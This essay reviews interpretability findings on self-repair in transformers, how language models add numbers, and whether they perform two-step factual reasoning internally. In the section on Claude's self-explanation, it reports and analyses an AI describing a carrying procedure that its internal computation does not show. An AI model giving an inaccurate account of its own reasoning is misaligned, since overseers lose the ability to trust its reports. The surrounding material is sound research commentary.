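Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token, a clear artefact of zeroing. Only the final rescaling could have caused this. Rescaling also occurred under the gentler ablations, but less consistently. For another head in that layer, on the tokens where it contributed most, the residual stream shrank in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 91% under resampling.

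Ahmad and colleagues make a more general criticism, which is that researchers don't control how strong their ablations are. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value $v$ for such a neuron on a scale they call the dose:

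$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the twin minus its activation on the original. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint, which doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 is the value on the twin. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting the neuron to zero then gives a dose of −4, which replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" four times the normal strength, rather than just deleting it. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs.

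They then varied the dose and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contributions were close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is what a component contributes at a dose of 0. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A spare part that switched on only after a failure would instead give a flat line and then a jump.

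One neuron in Gemma, for example, lowered the margin for the right verdict by 1.42 on true statements in the intact model. After a full swap to the twin's value, it raised the margin by 0.47. A change in rescaling can't explain this, because multiplying by a positive number can't change a sign. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the neuron always counteracts part of the main signal, which hurts when the signal is right and helps when researchers have reversed it. If so, the neuron is behaving as it ordinarily does, even though it seems to be reacting to damage.

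The release of opposition convincingly explains many of the responses on their task, but they go too far in presenting it as the explanation of self-repair in general. They tested one kind of judgement, read from a single token, and chose components whose outputs were recognisably connected with truth or falsehood. They also tested the two-name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. But a negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the main signal weakens, which an ordinary backup head would also do. The release of opposition doesn't easily explain Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups on this task already made a small positive direct contribution in the intact model, which roughly tripled when the name movers were removed.

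The evidence for compensation holds up despite this objection. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda found compensation with resample ablation, and Gupta and colleagues found it without switching off any heads. They rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using deliberately crude settings. The heads' combined direct effect fell by 1.70, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54. Evidence for erasure also comes from undamaged models, where neighbouring layers oppose each other. Estimates of the amount of repair are much less reliable, because they depend on the replacement value and how far it is from normal. A single percentage therefore can't describe how replaceable a component is.

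### Larger models

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether repair changes with model size. They used the six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. In each model, they zeroed or weakened the heads that contributed most to the correct name until they had removed roughly 0.8 of direct effect. The following table breaks down each model's response by source. The final loss is the direct effect removed minus the four kinds of repair, and a negative loss means that the model did better after the damage.

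| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Less copy suppression | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Rescaling | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
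| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered all of the loss, but the largest recovered only about a third. Most of the repair in the 410M model came from weaker copy suppression, whereas nearly all of it in the 1B and 1.4B models came from other attention heads. So even models with the same design and training data can compensate in different ways.

The larger models still have backup responses. In the 12B model, Gupta and colleagues took 34 heads that had responded to the damage and froze them at their normal outputs. The loss rose by 0.30, from 0.58 to 0.88, although the attention heads' net repair had been only 0.07. Changes in other heads may have cancelled much of these 34 heads' repair, but the researchers did not test this.

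They found signs of the same trend in OPT, a family of models from Meta. After 4-bit rounding, 41% of the lost direct effect reached the output in the 125M model and 98% in the 6.7B model. They also found repair in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to repair of 0.97. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51 of this, and weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32.

All of these results come from the two-name task. On factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model recovered about 70% of what it lost when whole layers were removed, so size alone doesn't determine the amount of repair. The largest model in any of these studies has 12 billion parameters. I found no measurement of self-repair in a frontier model, and making one would require internal values that developers of closed models don't generally share. If the Pythia trend continued, frontier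 models would repair little of this kind of damage, but six models from one family on one task are not enough to establish that.

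## Does a model add two numbers by one method or several?

Developers can examine the internal values of their own closed models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=" and found several pathways working on the same sum. Unlike the backup heads in GPT-2 small, these pathways are all active in the intact model, so the researchers didn't have to damage the model to find them.

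### A rough size and a last digit

One pathway estimates the sum. It detects that one number is near 36 and the other near 60, and supports answers near 92. Another works out the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and supports answers ending in 5. Near the end of the network, the two results combine to give 95.

A rough size and a last digit are enough to identify the sum because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. If it only narrows the sum to between 82 and 101, both 85 and 95 fit. Choosing the number nearest the estimate that has the right last digit gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 92 is off by 3 and leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 is off by 6 and leads to 85.

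This method doesn't need a carried digit. In the method taught at school, 6 + 9 makes 15, and carrying the 1 raises the number of tens from 3 + 5 = 8 to 9. The size estimate uses both numbers in full, so it already includes that extra ten.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper from the same team, give a slightly more complicated picture, with a coarse size pathway and a more precise one alongside the last-digit pathway. They also explain why the model has what they call lookup table features, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The units they studied add up their inputs and become active if the total is above zero. For two numbers $a$ and $b$, the total has the form

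$$f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c.$$

Therefore, $f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$. A unit that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So no such unit can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Some units have to detect particular pairs first, and later units can then respond to all pairs with the same sum.

The lookup features also work outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so the year here is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

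### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found the pathways by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's internal units affect each other and the output on one prompt. A graph of ordinary neurons would be hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million units called features. They trained it to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs with few features active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9.

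The graph connects the features that are active on the prompt. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. The researchers then remove the less influential features, which typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. Finally, they group similar features by hand.

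The graph therefore describes a replacement model, and Claude itself may work differently. For each prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors so that the replacement's output matches Claude's exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that the two use the same mechanism. The corrections are not small, since Ameisen and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of about 22% for their largest Haiku transcoder. They also tested a smaller, 18-layer model's replacement without corrections, using prompts where the original model's prediction was correct but not very confident. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

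The method also copies attention weights from the original model without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published come from the successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Two other limitations make redundancy easy to miss. A graph normally shows only active features, so it leaves out a backup that stays inactive until something else fails. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, and Gong and colleagues later did something similar with attention heads. The cross-layer transcoder can also merge work that several layers repeat, which makes the graph easier to follow but hides the duplication. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder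 for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

### Suppressing one pathway at a time

The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it on the original model. They changed one group of features at a time, usually by setting the features to the negative of their normal values.

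| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit pathway weakens, the size pathway stays mostly intact, and the answer becomes 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The last-digit pathway weakens, the size pathway stays mostly intact, and the answer becomes 91 |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | The model's probability spreads over a range of about 5 numbers |
| Rough size of either number | The size pathway weakens, and the last-digit pathway is unaffected |
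| Sum ends in 95 | The model's probability spreads over a wider range |

An answer of 98 is what we would expect if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the exact digits. The evidence that the pathways are separate is more convincing, since suppressing either one left the other mostly unchanged.

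These pathways complement each other rather than overdetermine the sum. If each could produce 95 alone, suppressing the last-digit pathway would have left the answer at 95. Instead, the model gave an answer of about the right size with the wrong last digit. Neither pathway is enough to determine the sum, since ten numbers below 100 end in 5 and several numbers are near 92. The coarse and more precise size pathways may overlap, but neither can supply the last digit. By contrast, a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could replace the step through Texas.

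The experiments leave open whether something else could take over from the last-digit pathway. Setting a feature to the negative of its normal value does more than remove it. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, this would be a dose of −3 if the feature is inactive on the comparison prompt. The researchers also kept the attention weights fixed. The backup heads in GPT-2 small take over partly by attending to a different name, so an experiment with fixed attention weights would miss a backup that works in the same way.

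### Heuristics and helices

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a quite different account of addition in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the problem and raise the scores of some possible answers, and the right answer gets the highest score because their combined effect raises it most. For example, they classified one neuron in layer 30 as responding to results from 4 to 6 and to results that match the pattern "005". The numbers whose scores it raises most include "5", "05" and "005", but also "948" and "891", so a single neuron can be a very imprecise guide to the answer.

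Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, start from how models represent numbers. They propose that a model places each number $n$ on a helix, which they describe with nine quantities. One is $n$ itself, and the other eight are

$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

The first quantity gives the number's size. Each pair of the others gives its position on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers, which is the same as its remainder after division by $T$. On the circle for $T = 10$, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding these angles gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm because it adds numbers like positions on a clock face. Since

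$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

a network that adds angles in this way has to multiply values from one number by values from the other.

In GPT-J, an older open model, they found that MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and that layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads use it to produce the logits. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix described the model's internal state better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions. They also found helices for the sum in two other models, and concluded that all three use the Clock algorithm. The fit alone doesn't establish this, because a helix for the sum shows how the model represents the result, and a model could arrive at the same helix by looking up pairs of digits.

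Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that their model split addition into parts much as Haiku does. It first approximated the sum, then refined it by computing the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The MLP layers mainly approximated the sum, and the attention layers mainly computed the remainders.

### Remainder sums in Llama 3.1 8B

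*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the most detailed account of the neurons involved. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving six places round.

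To test this, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the residual stream that carries the result after layer 18 and copied it from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. In over 60% of cases the model then output the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. When they used month questions that the model had answered wrongly, they recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

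Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of the additional errors in this second test came from problems with two large numbers, which suggests that the researchers missed some relevant neurons.

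The 28 neurons form six groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The groups work in parallel, each computing the remainder of the sum after division by its period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* illustrates this with 6 + 8. After division by 5, the remainders of 6 and 8 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. After division by 10, they are 6 and 8, which add up to 14, leaving a remainder of 4. Each neuron in a group adds its own vector, and only the total points to the right place on the circle.

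Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two values that it computes from the residual stream. In 17 of the 28 neurons, on questions about hours, one value depended mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. This would suit the Clock algorithm, which needs such products. But in ordinary addition, each value depended on both numbers, so the neurons don't follow the algorithm's formula neatly.

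With the 28 neurons' activations set to zero, the model still adds correctly 24% of the time, far above the 0.5% expected by chance. When Feucht and colleagues instead reversed the signs of the activations, accuracy fell to 3%. The rest of the model can therefore sometimes produce the right sum when the main signal is missing, but rarely when that signal is wrong.

### How far the remainder sums overlap

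For 36 + 59, a module of this kind would have to solve six small sums:

| Period | Remainders of 36 and 59 | Remainder of the sum | Numbers from 0 to 99 that fit | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 50 | 180° |
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 0 | 20 | 72° |
| 10 | 6 and 9 | 5 | 10 | 36° |
| 20 | 16 and 19 | 15 | 5 | 18° |
| 50 | 36 and 9 | 45 | 2 | 7.2° |
| 100 | 36 and 59 | 95 | 1 | 3.6° |

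These results overlap a great deal in exact arithmetic. The remainder for 100 determines all the others. The remainders for 2 and 5 together determine the remainder for 10, and those for 20 and 50 together determine the remainder for 100. If every group were perfectly accurate, the model could lose the five groups with smaller periods and still identify any sum below 100.

A neural network's values are only approximate, though. On the circle for 100, a sum of 95 is 3.6° from 94 and 96, so a small error could change the answer. On the circle for 2, odd and even numbers are 180° apart. Goodfire calls the reason for the smaller circles an open question, but suspects they make up for the imprecision of the larger ones.

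Feucht and colleagues' experiment with the two neurons for period 2 supports this. When they set both neurons to zero on the month questions, some of the probability moved from the right month to neighbouring months, which differ from it in being odd or even. If the other groups had fully duplicated the information about whether the month is odd or even, the probabilities would have stayed the same. The remainder sums therefore carry overlapping information about the answer, but at least one adds precision that the rest don't provide. Other groups could still be largely redundant. For instance, the period-5 group might add little to the period-10 group.

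The six groups are also only part of the mechanism. Their results all repeat every 100 numbers, so they cannot distinguish 14 from 114. This fits the model's tendency to output the sum plus 100. The researchers also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to change the model's answer by moving its position on them. Goodfire therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

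### Do these accounts conflict?

Many of the differences are in how researchers describe the computation, and several descriptions may fit the same mechanism. The last-digit pathway in Haiku computes a remainder, which repeats with period 10, and a circle with a long period carries information about size. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm. They also found features that match Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. Because they showed that simple heuristics feed into more complex ones, they suggest the term "graph of heuristics". A neuron that supports every answer ending in 5 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but like part of a repeating wave when studied with its neighbours.

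Some differences go beyond wording. Haiku has features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and repeating waves don't describe those features. Attention layers do most of the modular addition in Zhou and colleagues' model, but in Llama, MLP neurons do it. These results come from different models, so both may be right.

Haiku's lookup features also seem to differ from Llama's neurons, since each feature handles one pair of final digits, while a few neurons together handle every pair. The transcoder may cause some of this difference. Its features add their inputs, so they need separate lookups for the reason given above, but Llama's neurons multiply and don't need them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. Applying both methods to one model would help show how much of the difference comes from the tool.

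### What Claude says it did

Claude describes adding by the method taught at school, which none of these accounts includes. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for 36 + 59 and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95, and when they asked how it got there, it said it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". Their attribution graph for the answer 95 in this conversation showed the same input, lookup and sum features as before.

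Claude's reply is right that the model combines the 6 and the 9, but the graph shows only that the result ends in 5, not that it is 15 with a 1 to carry. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying or to adding the tens digits, though this isn't conclusive because the graph omits a lot. The change from 95 to 98 isn't conclusive either, because 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1, so the school method would give 98 too. Better evidence against carrying is that the size pathway stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit pathway.

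A more decisive test would replace the 6-and-9 lookup feature with one for 2 and 3. Both pairs give a last digit of 5, but 2 + 3 has no carry. The school method would then give 85, while a size estimate near 92 combined with a last digit of 5 would still give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to calculate them through a separate process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says more cautiously that this "may" account for the mismatch. The explanation is plausible, but asking Claude about one sum doesn't test it.

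Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation can't have helped produce the 95. To be faithful, it would have to match a computation that had already finished. That is possible in principle, because attention heads can retrieve information from earlier positions. A faithful report could be brief, but it would need to mention both the size and the last digit, as in "the sum is about 92 and ends in 5, so it must be 95."

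If Claude had written out the same steps before answering, they would have been a chain of thought, and their faithfulness would depend mainly on whether the answer depended on the text. Claude could then produce 95 by copying the 9 and the 5 from the written steps. One test would be to change the written tens digit from 9 to 8 and see whether the answer changed to 85. Claude might still use a lookup feature to work out that 6 + 9 is 15, but the written steps don't describe how it does that. The same sentence about carrying the 1 could therefore be a false report of how Claude produced one answer and a faithful chain of thought for another.

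## Does a model look up a two-step fact or work it out?

A model can answer a question that combines two facts by recalling one and then the other, or it may have memorised the answer to the whole question. Lindsey and colleagues examined this by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". It could do this as a person would, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the capital of Texas. Texas is the bridge entity, the middle item that the question doesn't mention. But a great deal of text mentions Dallas and Austin together, so the model could also have learned a shortcut, a direct association between the two cities.

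### The step through Texas

The attribution graph for this prompt contains both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" separately activates features that favour the name of a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to raise the score of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that this two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

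The researchers tested the graph on Claude itself by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that favour a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that favour a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers then swapped the bridge entity. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, found the features that represented California, and activated them in the original prompt while suppressing the Texas features. Claude answered "Sacramento". Other swaps worked too, although swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required activating their features more strongly.

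This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer. A model that used only the shortcut would still have output "Austin", because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. But the swap doesn't show that the Texas step is necessary for Claude to answer correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this step adds 3 to the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" and the shortcut adds 1. Replacing Texas with California turns the 3 into −3, so the total is −2 and the model outputs "Sacramento". If the researchers had only removed the Texas step, the shortcut's 1 would have remained and the model would still have output "Austin".

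To test whether each route is sufficient, one would have to cut the direct link while keeping the Texas features and, separately, neutralise the Texas features while keeping the direct link. Lindsey and colleagues report neither test. Suppressing Dallas weakens both routes, since both start there. Suppressing Texas, as in the addition experiments, does more than remove its support for "Austin". Each route may be enough to produce the answer alone, or the direct link may be too weak to do so.

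### Two kinds of shortcut

A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence of two-step reasoning. The model can instead rely on an association between the subject of the question and the answer, as with Dallas and Austin, or between the relation and the answer, in which case the wording of the question favours one answer whatever the subject is.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) discarded every two-step question that a model could answer from either of two shortened versions. One question was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. A model that also says "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is" may be relying on the subject, and one that says it after "The spouse of the performer is" may be relying on the relation.

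Training text offers many opportunities to learn a shortcut from the subject of a question to its answer. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, took 3,000 questions with two to four steps and counted how often the subject and the answer appeared in the same paragraph of Wikipedia. The two appeared together at least once for more than two-thirds of the questions, and over 10,000 times for some. One question asks for the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO. Twitter and the United States appear together so often that a model could answer without knowing who the CEO is. These counts show only that a model could have learned such a shortcut.

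Yang and colleagues used counts of this kind to build SOCRATES, a dataset of 7,232 two-step questions. They searched 4.8 billion documents and excluded questions whose subject and answer occurred together. They also estimated that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts, which casts doubt on conclusions that rest on it. The documents they searched don't exactly match any given model's training data, so a few questions in SOCRATES may still allow shortcuts.

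Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on SOCRATES. The best ones succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year, as in "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" Newer models do much better on similar questions, so these scores are mostly out of date. But the gap between countries and years still suggests that a model may work out one type of two-step fact and fail at another that looks just as simple.

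### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Biran and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared questions each model got right with ones it got wrong even though it could recall both facts. To find out when a model had identified the bridge entity, John Lennon, they copied the residual stream from one position and layer into a separate prompt that asked for a description of the copied content. If the output described Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present at that position and layer.

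When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity (Lennon or the equivalent) was present at the word "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, mostly in early layers. The answer appeared at the end of the prompt, usually in later layers. In the 32-layer version of Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 9 on average and the answer at around layer 14. Between those layers, attention carried information from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt.

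This order could explain the failures. Layers differ in what they can look up, so if the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may be unable to retrieve Lennon's spouse. In the same Llama model, the bridge entity appeared at layer 12 on average when the model failed, three layers later than when it succeeded. But this pattern held in only four of the six models. In the other two, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

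Biran and colleagues provide better evidence with a method they call back-patching. They took the stream from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer in a second run of the same prompt, so the model could process a partly computed answer with its early layers again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. But they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers led to the right answer, so some corrections may be luck, and nobody would know in advance which pair to use.

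The researchers describe the route through the bridge entity as one prominent pathway and say that others most likely exist. Their method often failed to find the bridge entity even when the model answered correctly. In those cases, the model may have used a shortcut, or the method may have missed the bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines questions with two to four steps and challenges the assumption that models resolve the steps one after another through successive layers.

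In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified a more specific cause in a small, eight-layer transformer. They trained it from scratch on facts about invented symbols, so it could not learn shortcuts from outside text. The model learned every fact individually, but its training included two-step questions about only some of them. They then tested it on combinations that were not in its training.

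| First fact | Second fact | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in two-step questions | Practised in two-step questions | Perfect accuracy |
| Learned only individually | Practised in two-step questions | Clear improvement late in training |
| Practised in two-step questions | Learned only individually | Near chance |
| Learned only individually | Learned only individually | Near chance |

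The model therefore failed whenever the second fact had never been part of a two-step question in training. Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn. When the question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers just convert it into an output. A simple linear formula predicts the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly. When the question needs two facts, the lower layers find only the bridge entity, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they have learned to do only for facts used that way in training.

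To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on the remaining facts. They presented these facts as internal vectors, in the form the lower layers would supply, and included no two-step questions. Accuracy on the failing combinations improved substantially. So a fact can be available to the lower layers but not the upper ones, and two-step reasoning may depend on the model learning the same fact twice. This duplication gives the model an ability it would otherwise lack, rather than a backup way to reach an answer it already has.

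The same network also succeeded on all four kinds of combination when its upper half reused the weights of its lower half, so that the stream passed through the same layers twice. This looped architecture resembles back-patching in that it uses the early layers a second time, but here the model trains with the repetition.

Larger models show a similar weakness with facts they have learned separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on fictional facts, so that the models could not rely on associations from earlier training. The models could combine two such facts if they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they succeeded only if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. Success in this setting is strong evidence of latent two-step reasoning. Failure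 is harder to interpret, because real facts appear in training data many times and in many contexts, which may make them available to more layers.

Putting the facts in the prompt does not always help either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. No model reliably did better, although the largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. Combining two facts therefore seems to need more training than these models had, even when both facts are in the prompt.

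### Changing one fact to see what else changes

Knowledge editing alters a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact. This can reveal a separate route to an answer before researchers have located it. *MQuAKE* (2023), a collection of multi-step questions for testing edited models, includes the question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" If an edit makes the model name Rishi Sunak as prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, its answer should change too. If the model still names Johnson's wife, it has probably stored that answer somewhere the edit didn't reach.

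Ju and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, using three editing methods. They edited one or more facts behind each of 3,000 multi-step questions, then asked each question in three wordings. In 15% to 24% of all cases, depending on the model and method, the model gave the new answer for every edited fact but still gave the old answer to at least one wording of the multi-step question. Among the cases where every edit succeeded, the range was 24% to 37%. The old answer also persisted more often when the subject and the answer frequently appeared together in Wikipedia, as one would expect if shortcuts were responsible.

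Redundant storage could explain some of these persistent answers, all of which Ju and colleagues attribute to shortcuts. If later layers hold their own version of the second fact, as in Zhang and colleagues' network, an edit to an earlier layer could change the answer to the simple question and leave the later version intact. The model would then go through the bridge entity and still reach the old answer. This could easily happen with ROME, one of the three editing methods, because it changes only a single MLP layer. An old answer that persists after an edit to the first fact is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because a model that identified the new prime minister would not be expected to name the old one's wife.

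Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. For questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than ten times, they identified neurons that contributed strongly to the old multi-step answer and set them to zero. The old answer became less common in every comparison. In Llama 2, for example, it fell from 32% to 25% of cases with ROME. But the share of cases with at least one correct new answer rose only from 17.7% to 19.2%, so the model often replaced the old answer with a different wrong one. Some of these neurons may also have been part of the two-step route, because the researchers selected them for supporting the old answer, whether or not they bypassed the bridge entity.

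In 39% to 58% of all cases, the edited models gave at least one answer that was neither the old nor the new one, even though every single-fact edit had worked. An old answer that survives editing is useful evidence of a shortcut, but a changed answer doesn't rule one out. The edited two-step route may have outweighed the shortcut, as in the swap from Texas to California.

### Frontier models without written reasoning

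Recent models can answer many two-step questions that they are unlikely to have memorised. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Most of the bridge entities were numbers, so the questions are comparable to the SOCRATES questions about years.

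Greenblatt combined largely unrelated facts to make memorised answers unlikely. Each type of question has enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. The questions also avoid phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may process as just another name for Andrew Johnson, turning a two-step question into a one-step question.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
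|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler has no information about the answer, but it raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two steps and from 18% to 34% on three. The filler gives the model more positions at which to process the question in parallel, but no more layers to work through in sequence, because every position passes through the same number of layers. The benefit may therefore come from several attempts at the same lookup, though Greenblatt didn't test this.

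The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of its reply to discourage reasoning and marked a response as wrong if it contained any. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and the service didn't return the reasoning text.

These results are hard to explain if models only look up two-step facts. But Greenblatt deliberately avoided questions with familiar shortcuts, so the results don't show what a model does when one is available. A model that can work out an element from Tesla's age may still rely partly on a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

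In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them newly invented. Four of the prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's international airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question identifies the city less directly than the last.

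| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani ran each of these prompts 20 or 50 times per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run. Subramani estimates from the whole set that Astra can manage four or five steps, compared with two or three for Sol, but calls the study unsystematic.

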